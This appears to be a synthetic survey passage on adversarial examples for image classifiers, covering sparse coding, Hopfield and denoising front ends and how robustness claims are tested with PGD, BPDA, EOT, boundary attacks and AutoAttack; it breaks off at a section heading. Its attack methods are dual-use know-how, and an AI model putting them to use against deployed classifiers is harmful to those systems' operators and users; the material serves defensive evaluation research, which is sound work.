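# Sparse coding, attractor networks and denoising as defences against adversarial images, and whether they survive adaptive attacks

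## Adversarial perturbations and three ways of trying to remove them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixel values, chosen to make the classifier mislabel the picture, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. The two pictures usually look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and picture they tested, a computer search found a nearly identical picture that the network mislabelled. Many of these pictures also fooled other networks trained on different data.

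One natural defence is to add a front end, a processing step that cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier. Three families of front end come from older work on perception, memory and signal processing. Sparse coding redescribes the picture as a combination of a few learned elements, in the hope that this description will leave out the perturbation. An attractor network moves the picture towards one of a set of stable states. A denoiser is a network trained to restore corrupted pictures. All three handle random noise well, but an attacker's perturbation is harder to remove because the attacker may know about the cleaning step and look for a perturbation that gets through it.

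### How small is small

Write x for the picture, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and δ for the perturbation. By the usual definition, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) set out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the attack succeeds if the classifier's top label for x + δ differs from the correct one while

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the size of δ. Most papers use the l-infinity or l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An l2 budget limits the overall size of the change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels.

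The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. The most common budget there is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which lets the attacker change each value by up to eight of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing every value by the full amount produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. An l2 budget of 1.74 would also allow an attacker to change only three values, each from black to full brightness. A defence can therefore do well under one norm and badly under the other, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

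Some researchers instead look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as this minimal change, and defines the classifier's robustness at a given picture as the size of that change. Szegedy and colleagues also minimised the l2 length, but noted that finding the true minimum is hard in general, so their search only approximated it. Every practical attack has this limitation. When a search finds nothing within the budget, a better search might still succeed, so Salvatore and colleagues treat measured robust accuracy (the share of test pictures still classified correctly after the attack) as an upper bound on the true figure.

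### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the explanation from which most later work starts. It works without a deep network, in a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total, the score. Suppose the picture has 1,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 0.031. To increase the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.031 to the score, and all 1,000 together add about 0.31.

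If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √1000 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.01. The adversarial perturbation would flip the classification of a picture whose score lies 0.2 from the dividing line. Random changes almost certainly wouldn't, because the score would have to move by about twenty standard deviations.

In general, an adversarial perturbation that changes each pixel by ε moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Changes of the same size with random signs move it by about εm√n. The adversarial perturbation therefore has about √n times the effect, and this factor grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only ε. If the perturbation's l2 norm is limited instead, the best perturbation points in the direction of the weight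 vector, and its effect is again about √n times that of a random one of equal length.

Experiments show the same gap in real networks. Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. To make a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misread every digit, they needed an average distortion of about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where ink is 1 and paper is 0. Random noise more than four times as strong, with a standard deviation of 0.3, made the same network misread 4.3% of the digits. Accuracy was still 51% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

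Researchers disagree about how far the linear argument applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave almost linearly because linear behaviour makes them easy to train. They tested this with a one-step attack that treats the network as linear and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. On MNIST, with a large ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting digits. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to another along the line from a picture to its adversarial version. The two lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries than a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps beat single-step attacks, which would not happen if the networks were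 truly linear.

These objections count against the claim that linearity explains everything, but they mostly don't affect the argument that many small changes add up, which needs only a gradient made up of many small components over a short distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a result of this sort for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random weights. Under mild conditions on the input, one step along the gradient, of a length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, flips a two-class decision with probability at least 0.95, where ‖x‖ is the length of the picture as a vector and d is the number of its entries. In the linear case, this distance follows from the fact that a random weight vector w is nearly at right angles to any given picture. The score w·x is therefore only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d in size, and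 a move of length about ‖x‖/√d along w cancels it. For a CIFAR-sized picture, that is about 2% of its length, up to a constant. For convolutional networks, the proof also has to show that the gradient hardly changes direction over such a distance. It covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions before any training, so it explains why untrained networks are vulnerable but not whether training could fix this.

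### The bet behind cleaning

Some theorists have gone further and argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews their results. One result applies even to a perfect classifier, provided that the images are spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values and no class clusters too densely anywhere in it. Another is that adversarial examples can be avoidable only if the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

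Photographs appear to fit the theorem's exception much better than its assumption. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural pictures of one CIFAR-10 class vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent ways, within a space of 3,072 dimensions. The set of inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to a class had an effective dimension of about 3,060. This set fills nearly the whole space, so any picture lies close to it. They attribute adversarial examples to this mismatch. Across 18 networks, they found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but this is a correlation, and they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on the cause.

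Still, the figures show how a front end could help. If clean pictures occupy a thin region and a perturbation mostly pushes a picture off it, then pushing the picture back should remove most of the harm. Sparse coding, attractor networks and denoisers describe this region, and return pictures to it, in different ways. But Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial examples within the region of natural pictures, and a front end that returns every picture to that region will leave such examples as they are.

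### Sparse coding and the locally competitive algorithm

Sparse coding began as a model of vision. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give the form that matters here. A picture s is a weighted sum of elements from a learned dictionary Φ, plus noise. The elements, or atoms, are small patterns such as an edge at a certain angle, and there are often more of them than pixels. Describing a picture means finding the coefficients a that minimise

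E(a) = ½‖s − Φa‖² + λ Σ C(aᵢ).

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises every nonzero coefficient, usually by its absolute value, C(a) = |a|, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Raising λ gives a description that uses fewer atoms but is less accurate. The classifier can then take as input either the coefficients that minimise the sum or the image Φa reconstructed from them.

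No single formula gives the minimum, so something has to search for it. The locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, is a recurrent network that does this with one unit per atom. Each unit k has an internal state uₖ and an output aₖ, which follow

τ duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ (the sum runs over all n ≠ k),

aₖ = uₖ − λ if uₖ > λ, and 0 otherwise.

Here bₖ = φₖ·s measures how well atom k matches the picture, Gₖₙ = φₖ·φₙ is the overlap between two atoms, and τ sets the speed. This version allows only positive coefficients. Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust*, explain the terms. The match with the picture charges a unit up. The term −uₖ makes the charge leak away, so a unit without enough input becomes inactive. The sum is the inhibition from active units, which suppress others that would represent the same part of the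 picture. Once the units settle, their outputs are the sparse code.

An example with two atoms shows the effect. Let φ₁ and φ₂ have length 1 and overlap 0.6, set λ = 0.2, and let the picture be exactly φ₁. The matches are b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.6. At first both units charge up, and the second crosses the threshold for a while. But the first grows faster, and its inhibition pushes the second back down. At rest u₁ = 1, so a₁ = 0.8, and u₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12, which is below the threshold. The code is therefore (0.8, 0). The network correctly attributes the whole picture to atom 1, at a slightly reduced strength because of the penalty on coefficients.

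An ordinary network layer has no such competition, so it would apply the same threshold to b₁ and b₂ separately and return (0.8, 0.4), as though atom 2 were half present. The LCA's code is the better description because its objective E is lower, at 0.18 compared with 0.292.

Suppose an attacker now adds t times atom 2 to the picture. The matches become 1 + 0.6t and 0.6 + t. As long as the second unit stays off, its state is

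u₂ = 0.6 + t − 0.6(0.8 + 0.6t) = 0.12 + 0.64t,

and this exceeds 0.2 only when t exceeds 0.125. Up to that point atom 2 does not appear in the code at all, whereas without competition its coefficient would rise from the start, to 0.4 + t. This is the protection that sparse coding offers. The first coefficient, however, moves at once, from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.6t. An active unit has already passed its threshold, and from there on it responds to the picture just as a linear classifier does. A real code for a photograph may have dozens of active units, and every one of them gives the attacker a direction in which the code yields immediately. Small changes in those directions can add up in the classifier behind, as they did with the thousand pixels.

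The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on its direction, and Paiton and colleagues based their case for sparse coding on this. If we take the part of atom 2 that is at right angles to atom 1, scale it to length 1 and add t times the result, the code stays at exactly (0.8, 0) until t reaches 0.1. Beyond that, the second unit switches on and the first one weakens. A unit without competition doesn't respond to anything at right angles to its own atom, however large, so its output still indicates a full match even as the picture looks less and less like the atom. They argue that competition makes units more selective, so that a perturbation has to resemble a unit's preferred pattern to change its output much, and would then be more likely to mean something to a human viewer.

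With photographs, programs usually slide small atoms across the picture, and only units with overlapping fields of view inhibit one another, as *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes for a brain-inspired chip. A related method drops this competition and takes much less computation. It expresses the picture in a fixed set of patterns that do not overlap, such as wavelets, keeps the few largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) argue that this should help because small changes do their damage by adding up over many dimensions, and a front end that passes only a few leaves less to add up. They also point out that an attacker who knows the front end will align the perturbation with only the part of the classifier's weights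 that the surviving patterns can still reach, instead of the full set.

### Hopfield networks

Springer and colleagues give a second reason why sparse coding might resist attack: the network settles to a fixed point, and a small change to the picture will rarely push it out of the right basin, the set of starting points that lead to the same fixed point. This argument fits a single LCA layer with the absolute-value penalty less well than some other networks. The layer's objective is convex, so each picture has in effect one fixed point and there are no rival basins. The picture is also a constant input, so changing it shifts the fixed point itself.

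In the network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982, the picture only sets the starting state. After that the network runs on its own and comes to rest in one of its memories. It has n units, each with a value sᵢ of +1 or −1, and symmetric connections wᵢⱼ between them. To store a set of patterns, one sets each wᵢⱼ to the sum, over the patterns, of the product of their ith and jth elements, with no connection from a unit to itself. Units that agree in most memories then pull towards agreement. Recall goes one unit at a time: a unit adds up the values of the others, weighted by its connections, and takes the sign of the total. Each such update lowers the energy

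E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

or leaves it unchanged, so the network has to come to rest eventually. The resting states are its attractors, and with few enough patterns the stored ones are among them.

An attractor network might store two patterns of eight elements: A, which is all +1, and B, which is four +1 followed by four −1. Any two elements in the same half have matching signs in both patterns, so the connection between them has strength 2. Elements in different halves match in A but differ in B, so the contributions cancel and the connection is 0. Each half therefore settles to the sign of its majority, independently of the other.

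Suppose the network starts from A with the last element flipped to −1. The other three elements of that half are +1, so the flipped unit receives an input of 2 × 3 = 6 and turns back to +1. The energy falls from −12 to −24, and the network has recovered A exactly. An LCA code cannot match this, because its active coefficients retain part of any change that affects them.

If three of the last four elements are flipped, the one that still has its correct value receives 2 × (−3) = −6 and turns to −1 as well. The energy again falls from −12 to −24, and the network settles at B. No internal measure distinguishes this from a correct recall, but the network has retrieved the wrong memory. The states with two of the last four elements flipped form a ridge between the two basins, at energy −8. From there, the outcome depends on which unit happens to update first.

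The same process that erases a small error completes a larger one, so an attacker only needs to push the image across the ridge. The location of the change matters as much as its size. Two flipped elements are harmless if there is one in each half, because the other elements in that half correct it, but two in the same half put the network on the ridge. Random errors scatter across the halves, whereas an attacker can put both in the same one.

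This example, with only eight elements and two memories, is a toy. The original network can store only about 0.14 random patterns per unit before recall breaks down, and it also has resting states that nobody stored, such as the negatives of A and B. Later networks called dense associative memories sharpen the energy around each memory and store far more patterns. In all of these networks, protection depends on how far a picture lies from the edge of its basin in the attacker's chosen direction.

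### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes a picture into a shorter code and rebuilds the picture from it. A denoising autoencoder does this from a damaged copy. During training, a program takes a clean picture x, adds random noise η, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ at each pixel, and adjusts the network r to minimise the average of

‖r(x + η) − x‖².

The network cannot determine from one noisy picture exactly which clean one lies behind it, so its best output is an average of the likely candidates. To produce a good average, it has to learn what clean pictures look like. As Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) recall in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, for small σ the correction r(x) − x of an ideal denoiser points in the direction that raises the picture's probability fastest, so the denoiser pushes odd pictures towards likelier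 ones. Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, train on much the same task at many levels of noise.

Fumero and colleagues also connect denoisers to attractor networks. When an autoencoder repeatedly processes its own output, the picture often settles at a fixed point with a basin around it, as in a Hopfield network. This happens wherever the network is contractive, meaning that it brings nearby inputs closer together, and training against noise encourages that. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers, and in those with short codes the attractors tended to be copies of training pictures. If such an autoencoder were applied repeatedly as a front end, it would replace the input with a training picture instead of repairing it.

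The training objective is a problem for defence because it averages over random noise. Take an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and noise with σ = 0.1. A typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, but it is spread over all 784 dimensions, so its size along any one direction fixed in advance is typically only about 0.1. A perturbation of length 1 is about a third as long as the noise, but if it lies entirely along one such direction, it reaches ten standard deviations, and training has given the network almost no examples that far out.

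Even a denoiser that works perfectly can also fail to remove an adversarial perturbation. Suppose all clean pictures lay on a flat 50-dimensional surface in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the denoiser moved every input to the nearest point on that surface. It would reduce random noise to about 22% of its length, since √(50/1000) ≈ 0.22, but it would leave a perturbation that lay within the surface unchanged.

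In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) computed perturbations against four MNIST classifiers, which then misclassified between 99.6% and 100% of the digits. A denoising autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, and on no adversarial examples, reduced the errors to between 4.9% and 11.5%. Training with stronger noise, at σ = 0.5, was less effective and left errors of 10% to 16.3%. Simple blurring also helped. The widest blur they tried cut the convolutional network's errors on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its errors on clean digits from 0.9% to 4%. They concluded that the perturbations were mostly fine-grained and simple in structure, and therefore easy to remove.

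Gu and Rigazio then treated the front end and classifier as a single network and attacked that. The front end was an autoencoder trained on adversarial examples, which had removed at least 90% of the errors. The new attack succeeded with smaller perturbations than the old one. The average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional network, and to between 44% and 59% of its former value for the other three networks. They report the same weakness in the denoiser trained on random noise. They suggest that the autoencoder learned without reference to the classifier's task and introduced blind spots of its own. The networks were small and the digits simple, but the result is a problem for the whole approach, because a front end that removed nearly all the errors from one attack had made the complete system easier to fool.

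### Adversarial training, the usual comparison

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of adding a front end. It trains the network on adversarial images made against it as training goes on. The aim is to find weights that minimise the average of the worst loss that any δ within the budget can cause. In practice, an attack supplies an approximate worst case for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean picture and the loss on the picture after their one-step attack. The error rate of their MNIST network under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, as expected from the coin-toss arithmetic. Since the test used the same attack as the training, the 17.9% is little evidence of how the network would do against stronger ones.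 But the method has held up better than most, and Salvatore and colleagues call it the dominant defence. Under the standard budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network in their study had a robust accuracy of 0%, while one of the adversarially trained networks reached 71.07%.

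## How a claim of robustness is tested

A robust accuracy such as 71.07% depends on the attack as well as the network, and a weaker attack would have given a higher figure for the same network. Many defences have looked strong only because they were tested with weak attacks, so the evidence on sparse codes, attractor networks and denoisers is hard to judge without knowing how the attacks work and how they fail.

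### What the claim has to state

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that every defence needs a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A network that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one, so defenders should claim robustness to untargeted attacks. The attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a norm and a budget, and a fair test has to keep to them. If defenders claim robustness to perturbations with an l2 length of up to 1.5, a successful attack under an l-infinity budget of 0.1 may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues concede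 that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend their use by arguing that a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A claim should also include the dataset and the accuracy on clean images, since a front end that blurs away the perturbation may blur away the object too. A complete claim might be that a system correctly labels 90% of CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 60% under an untargeted white-box attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

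### What the attacker knows

In a transferred attack, which requires the least knowledge of the target, the attacker computes perturbations on another network and hopes that they also fool the target. This works surprisingly often. In a partial-knowledge attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights but computes the perturbation as though there were no front end. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it. They consider surviving such attacks a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect the defence to withstand other attackers.

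A query-only black-box attacker doesn't have the weights but can submit pictures to the complete system, including the front end, and read the output. This attacker can find out when the front end has removed a perturbation, and try another. A white-box attacker knows the weights, the front end and how they fit together. That knowledge is of little use if the attacker runs a standard attack that the defence happens to block. An adaptive attacker works out why the standard attack fails and designs one that works. Gu and Rigazio used partial knowledge when they attacked their classifiers alone, and their attack on the autoencoder and classifier together was adaptive.

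A claim of robustness should hold even if the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still keep a secret, as encryption does with its keys, if the secret is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Carlini and colleagues let a defence keep random numbers secret if it draws new ones for each image. They do not allow the secret to be a fixed random vector added to the classifier's output, because an attacker could find it by subtraction.

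The official US vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its latest edition, a draft released on 9 November (NIST, 2026), concentrates on attacks against AI agents. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the terms that matter for image classifiers. An evasion attack alters an input to a finished model to change its prediction. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, black-box attackers have little or none, and grey-box attackers fall in between. The edition's definition of white-box "encompasses the notion of adaptive attacks", but many defence papers use "white-box" more loosely, for any attack that has access to the weights.

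### Following the gradient

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about the correct label y. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, also called the gradient sign attack, computes it only once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

In a deep network the gradient changes as a single-step attack moves the image, so the direction that was best at the start may be poor by the end. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attack was meant to demonstrate linearity, not to test defences seriously, and that many defences stop it almost completely.

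Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update for an l-infinity budget as

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

The step size is α, and Proj moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. Suppose a pixel starts at its original value of 0.500, the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 0.531 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 0.539, and the projection puts it back at 0.531. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel reverses direction, which the one-step attack cannot do. For an l2 budget, each step has length α in the direction of the gradient, and the projection shortens the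 total change to length ε whenever it exceeds ε.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It maximises

L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖,

where λ sets the price of a larger change. If λ is too high, the attack stays close to the original picture and fails. If λ is too low, it succeeds with an unnecessarily large change. A binary search over λ finds the value between the two that gives the smallest successful perturbation. The result for each picture is a distance, and from the full list of distances one can read off the accuracy at every budget at once.

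The choice of loss can decide the outcome of the test. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Classifiers compute these probabilities from raw scores, and if the correct class leads the second by 120 points, the second class's probability is about 10⁻⁵². Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction in which to change the image. Dividing all scores by ten restores the gradient without changing any predicted label.

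In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network that had this problem. Under a budget of 0.031, an improved PGD attack with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. When they switched to a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores and targeted nine wrong classes in turn, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

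### A front end that hides the gradient

Suppose a very simple front end rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the 1,000-pixel linear classifier described earlier, whose weights are all +0.01 or −0.01. A pixel at 0.62 becomes 0.6, even if the attacker first raises it by 0.001. The output of the rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it started. The attack fools no pictures, and the robust accuracy appears to equal the clean accuracy.

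Adversarial perturbations still exist. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise a pixel from 0.63 to 0.661, which rounds to 0.7 instead of 0.6. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the change the attacker made. If the pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding points, about 31% of them lie close enough to a threshold to cross it in the direction the attacker wants, so the average change per pixel is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without rounding. All 1,000 pixels together again move the score by about 0.31, which is enough to change the class of a picture whose score lies 0.2 from the dividing line.

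This is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial images. Rounding can give real protection in other cases. If every pixel started exactly on a tenth, no change of 0.031 would reach a threshold, and the front end would erase the perturbation. PGD fails in both cases, so we cannot tell from its failure whether the protection is real or the gradient is only masked.

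Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way round such a step, called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Write g for the front end and f for the classifier's loss. The attack runs in three steps:

1. Pass the current picture x through the real front end and the classifier, and compute the loss f(g(x)).
2. To get the gradient, replace g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A front end that cleans pictures changes them only slightly, so the identity function, which changes nothing, will often do. The gradient is then simply that of f at the cleaned picture g(x).
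3. Take a PGD step with this gradient and repeat.

In the rounding example, BPDA's gradient is the classifier's weights, so the attack raises every pixel with a positive weight, lowers the rest, and gets past the rounding. With deeper networks each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The replacement should apply only to the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became much weaker or failed when they also removed the real front end from the forward computation. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) reports that 50 rounds of BPDA reduced accuracy to below 5% for several front ends, including one that rounds pixel values to fewer bits.

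The most effective stand-in depends on the defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) compared several in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Against a front end that recodes each pixel value as a row of on-off switches, attacks using the identity function left 18.5% accuracy, while attacks using a small network trained to imitate the recoding left 3.7%. Against a defence built on JPEG compression, the identity function made the attack stronger, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9%. Testing both defences with the same stand-in would therefore have overstated the robustness of one of them.

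Random front ends cause a different problem. If the front end adds fresh noise to each picture, a gradient computed from one run partly reflects that run's noise. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, runs the system n times on the same picture and averages the gradients:

∇L ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇Lᵣ (the sum runs over n random draws r).

Averaging n independent draws shrinks the random part of the average by a factor of √n, so 20 draws reduce it to about 22% of its original size. As a check, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to a single value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the randomness wasn't what stopped it, and the attack itself is probably faulty.

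Front ends that run for many steps, such as attractor networks and repeated denoisers, can make the gradient vanish. If every step halves the distance to a fixed point, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, over 50 steps. Within a basin the tiny gradient is accurate, because small changes do disappear. But it does not show the attacker where the basin ends, and at that edge the output jumps, as it does at a rounding threshold. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem by searching only among pictures that the front end, g, does not change. They write the picture as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and adjust z instead of the pixels. The gradient can then be computed without the front end. For a denoiser that returns pictures to the region of natural images, h could be an image generator whose outputs lie in that region.

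### Attacks that use only the output

An attacker can also work without access to the model's gradients. If the system outputs its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each colour value of each pixel and measuring how the scores change. One such estimate for a CIFAR-10 image takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries. Other score-based attacks try random changes and keep those that move the scores towards a misclassification.

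A decision-based attack needs only the final label. The best known, the Boundary Attack, starts from a picture that the system already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original. It moves this picture towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that would make the label correct again. The picture travels along the boundary between right and wrong labels and ends up close to the original. According to Carlini and colleagues, the perturbations it finds are often about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but it needs far more queries, and more than 100,000 is not unusual for a black-box attack. Rounding, vanishing gradients and badly scaled scores make little difference to it. Randomised defences are harder to attack this way, because the same picture may get a different label on the next query.

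### Signs that the attack has failed

Carlini and colleagues list results that should not occur if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues give a similar list for gradient masking.

- Accuracy stays above chance at a very large budget. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.
- A larger budget does not cause more errors, even though it permits every perturbation that the smaller one did.
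- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box or transferred attack fools pictures that the white-box attack leaves correctly labelled. The white-box attacker could have run the weaker attack too, so this order points to masked gradients.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial pictures that the gradient attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps, or restarting from other random points, changes the result greatly. The search had then not finished.

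The rounding example produces the fourth sign, because a partial-knowledge attack computed on the bare classifier finds the right perturbation immediately, while white-box PGD finds nothing. Croce and Hein found a real case on CIFAR-10. One network's accuracy was 39.99%, 32.34% and 79.28% under their three white-box attacks, the last matching its accuracy on clean images. A black-box attack reduced it to 20.44%.

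White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million. They also warn that a defence can pass every check on their list and still be ineffective, because the checks cover only mistakes that people have made before.

### AutoAttack and unusual defences

Authors can easily choose step sizes, losses and restarts that make an attack too weak, either by mistake or because they hope their defence works. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the budget, halve the step when progress slows, and resume from the best point found so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses the loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third attack,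 FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and succeeds on a picture if any of them does, because one attack can fail completely where another works. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under two of the other attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that AutoAttack became the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, which also lists the best known accuracy for each model.

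Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its settings don't change to suit the defence. To measure how much AutoAttack misses as a result, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that tries out combinations of standard attack parts on a given defence. These parts include search algorithms, losses, BPDA stand-ins and the removal of layers that obstruct the attack. On 10 of 24 networks, the program found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was for a network that can refuse to classify suspicious pictures. Its robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack and 26.87% under the program's sequence of eight attacks.

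On five leading adversarially trained networks, by contrast, the two methods differed by at most 0.08 points. These networks have no unusual parts, and AutoAttack's methods suit them well. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks would have failed altogether on front ends with steps like rounding, so Yao and colleagues had to add BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. A table that compares a front end with adversarial training under AutoAttack alone may therefore favour the front end, because the front end's measured robustness is more likely to fall under a better attack.

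Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a program can ever replace the person who designs the attack. They read the paper and the code, guess which part of the defence stops ordinary attacks, build the simplest attack that deals with that part, and revise the guess if the attack fails. They insist on a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack, because otherwise even a perfect search may find an image that maximises the loss but is still classified correctly. The results so far are consistent with automation being useful without replacing the designer. The program of Yao and colleagues beat some attacks designed by hand, but on one defence it left 3.07% accuracy where Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0%.

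Calling an attack "adaptive" does not make it a good test of a defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that authors often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The credibility of a robustness claim therefore depends on how the attack dealt with the front end, and on whether anyone without a stake in the defence has tried to break it.

### Why the figure is an upper bound

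If an attack misses a perturbation that works, the image is wrongly counted as robust, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true value but never lower. Adding another attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Testers should combine the results of several attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools pictures 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools pictures 21 to 50. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they fool 50 pictures, so the robust accuracy is at most 50%.

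As Athalye and colleagues note, one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to rule out every possible attack. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so comparing two defences' scores does not establish which is more robust. If a front end scores 75% and an adversarially trained network 71%, the front end may be more robust, or it may only have faced a weaker attack.

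Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein report both a proven lower bound and an upper bound from AutoAttack for an MNIST network trained to be provably robust. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.3, its accuracy is at least 93.32% and at most 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided.

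## What has been proved about sparse representations

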